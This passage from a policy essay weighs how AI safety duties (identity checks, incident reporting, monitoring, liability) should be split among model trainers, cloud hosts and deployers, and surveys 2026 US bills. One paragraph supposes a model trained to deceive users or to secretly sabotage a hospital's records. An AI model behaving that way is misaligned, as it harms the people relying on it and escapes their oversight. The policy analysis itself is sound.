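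Checking every customer's identity would catch some criminals who reuse their accounts, but it would also deter people with private medical or legal questions. It makes more sense to check customers who want fewer refusals or unusually powerful tools. Compute providers should check only large hosts, for the same reasons that know-your-customer rules should be limited in general. A download site could check people before giving them open weights, but one verified user could share the file with everyone else.

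A cloud company that has promised a customer confidentiality can usually still report an incident to the lab by describing what the model did, without sending the customer's text. The contract should specify in advance when the cloud company may share that text if the lab needs it to correct a dangerous fault.

### What goes wrong when companies share duties

Sharing a duty can make everyone less careful. If two companies independently check the same activity and each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous cases, only 1 per cent gets past both. But if each relaxes because it expects the other to look, and misses 40 per cent, 16 per cent gets past both, which is more than the 10 per cent that one careful company would miss alone. Tuch describes a similar problem in large business deals, where lawyers, banks and accountants all act as gatekeepers and leave gaps between them. For each task, the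 law should therefore name one company that remains responsible even if others help.

A law could also require hosts to tell trainers about serious incidents within, say, 24 hours. Otherwise, the 72-hour reporting deadlines in state law may never start for a trainer that doesn't hear about an incident. Tuch similarly wants gatekeepers to share information with each other, because none of them may suspect anything until they combine their evidence. For example, AWS and Google might each see a few odd requests to Claude that only Anthropic could connect.

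Hosts also need some legal protection when they report a suspicion. Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to give immunity to gatekeepers who report suspected wrongdoing in good faith. Broad immunity would let a gatekeeper send a report and stop checking, while under narrow immunity the report could increase the gatekeeper's liability by proving that it knew of the danger. A reasonable compromise for AI would protect a host from customer lawsuits over honest reports, but not from the consequences of continuing to serve an obvious attacker.

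Having several companies monitor the same requests also causes problems. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly flagged about 10,000 harmless requests out of ten million. If a trainer, a host and a deployer each ran such a filter, and the filters made different mistakes, together they would wrongly flag nearly 30,000. The companies might also keep three copies of people's private conversations, which hackers could steal. It would be better for the host to keep the flagged requests, the deployer to keep a record of what its tools did, and the trainer to see only what it needs to investigate an incident.

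Contracts can make such a division work without a separate rule for every company. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators require firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and to act against third parties that break the rules. A lab could require a cloud company to keep certain filters on, and the cloud company could require its customers to run agents in sandboxes. Van Loo warns that poorly designed duties of this kind create unaccountable authority. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf shows how much power a supplier already has over a customer. A customer accused of breaking a safety term should therefore be able to appeal to someone other than the supplier.

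Small deployers may be unable to afford these duties. A compliance programme that costs $500,000 would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million a year, but only 0.005 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small companies from written safety plans and regular audits, but should still require them to stop an agent that they know is attacking someone. Hosts could also sell sandboxes and filters that are switched on by default, since one host can build them for less than a thousand start-ups would spend building their own.

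Strict duties also push people towards running models locally. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a hosted model and the host stops 600 of them. It then introduces identity checks that raise the share it stops to 90 per cent, but 300 of the 1,000 switch to local models. The host now stops 630 of the remaining 700, only 30 more than before, and can no longer monitor the 300 who left. The checks also inconvenience all its honest customers. They would be much more useful for a closed model with abilities that no open model can match.

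### Where current proposals put the duties

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of using a model's training compute to decide which rules apply. Its sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The duties could then extend to everything such a company does, including how it runs models internally and protects its technical secrets.

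They give several reasons for moving away from compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used too little computation to cross the usual American threshold. What should count as training is also unclear. A company might use another model to generate the training data, restart a failed run, or sell a model that keeps learning while customers use it. A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would have a worse problem, because developers could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

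Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and can become risky when internal processes fail. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The bank comparison fits the Hugging Face break-in well, since OpenAI's slow response was largely an organisational failure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, which they stress is illustrative, would leave out some important developers. Judging by their 2025 accounts, Z.ai and MiniMax would probably have fallen short of it, even with salaries included. A company that only hosts models would not be covered at any size, even if the threshold were lower.

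American lawmakers have proposed several other arrangements, none of which had become law according to the latest reports on each.

| Proposal | Who has the main duties | Would it cover a company that only hosts models? | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers | Unclear | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million have the heaviest | Apparently not | House discussion draft, June 2026 |
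| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Apparently not | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
| National AI Charter Act | Every "AI company" | Depends on a missing definition | Framework, not an introduced bill, November 2026 |

The Trump America AI Act, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, goes furthest towards sharing responsibility. It would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Great American AI Act, from House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would subject large developers to outside audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*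 (2026) reports opposition to the act from industry, civil society and labour groups.

In September, Semafor reported a growing view in Congress that the Senate draft was the only bill with a chance before 2027. Its negotiators are the majority leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block an unsafe model's release, subject to a challenge in court. No text was public at that point.

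*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the senators' draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described mandatory testing before release as an idea that people had "floated".

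If Congress regulated only developers and stopped states from regulating anyone else for the same risks, a host like Fireworks might have no specific safety duties. Congress could avoid this by letting states fill any gaps in the federal law.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress to operate, and smaller ones to get a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Jayapal argues in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that AI's risks are connected and come from market structure and the pursuit of profit.

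The plan would separate AI infrastructure from AI systems. This could reduce the power of the big clouds, but more requests would pass between separate companies, where monitoring gaps arise. The framework would need a duty of notice to compensate. It also needs to define "AI company", because it is currently unclear whether the term covers Fireworks, Cursor or a data centre that rents out chips.

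The leading companies disagree mostly about how much power the government should have over trainers. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic wants an agency that can block a dangerous release. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing centre but doesn't say whether the centre should be able to block such a release. Google prefers to have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body. Meta rejects review before release and instead offers the government access to partly trained models.

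Microsoft's 2023 blueprint covers other parts of the supply chain in the most detail. It proposes licensing data centres used for training and requiring companies to know their "cloud", "customers" and "content". Microsoft owns a large cloud business, so it was proposing duties for itself, although licences can protect established companies from new competitors.

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry body for AI similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a government agency. Lawfare describes a version whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Unless companies that host models joined too, the body could make a lab test its model but couldn't make a host report how people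 misused it.

### The best case for each side

The best argument for keeping the main duties on trainers is that nobody else can find some faults. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if training makes a model inclined to deceive people, its users will generally be unable to detect this and may be the victims. For example, a hospital can't inspect a chatbot's weights for a hidden tendency to sabotage the hospital's records, even though it can check whether the chatbot gives correct opening hours.

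Trainers are also easier to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies that build frontier systems, while rules on use could reach almost any business. A Texas bill they discuss would have required risk plans and impact assessments for decisions affecting access to jobs and services. Its wording was so broad that a small business might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad.

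Caputo adds that regulators could once follow frontier AI by tracking the enormous amounts of computing and energy that training needed, and could roughly predict the resulting models' abilities. Computation at run time has weakened that advantage but not removed it, because the leading labs still spend far more than almost anyone else.

The best argument for moving duties to hosts and deployers is that the same ability can be useful or dangerous depending on who uses it. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a model with extensive knowledge of viruses, which could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. A trainer can only keep or remove that knowledge for everyone, but a host or deployer can give it to a vaccine laboratory and refuse it to an anonymous customer.

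Hosts are also sometimes the only companies a government can regulate. An American regulator has little power to make Moonshot, which is in China, test a model, but it could bar Fireworks from serving the model in the United States until somebody had tested it. Evaluation fits trainers best, but for foreign open-weight models the host may have to pay for it. Several hosts could share the cost of one evaluation, since they would all serve the same weights.
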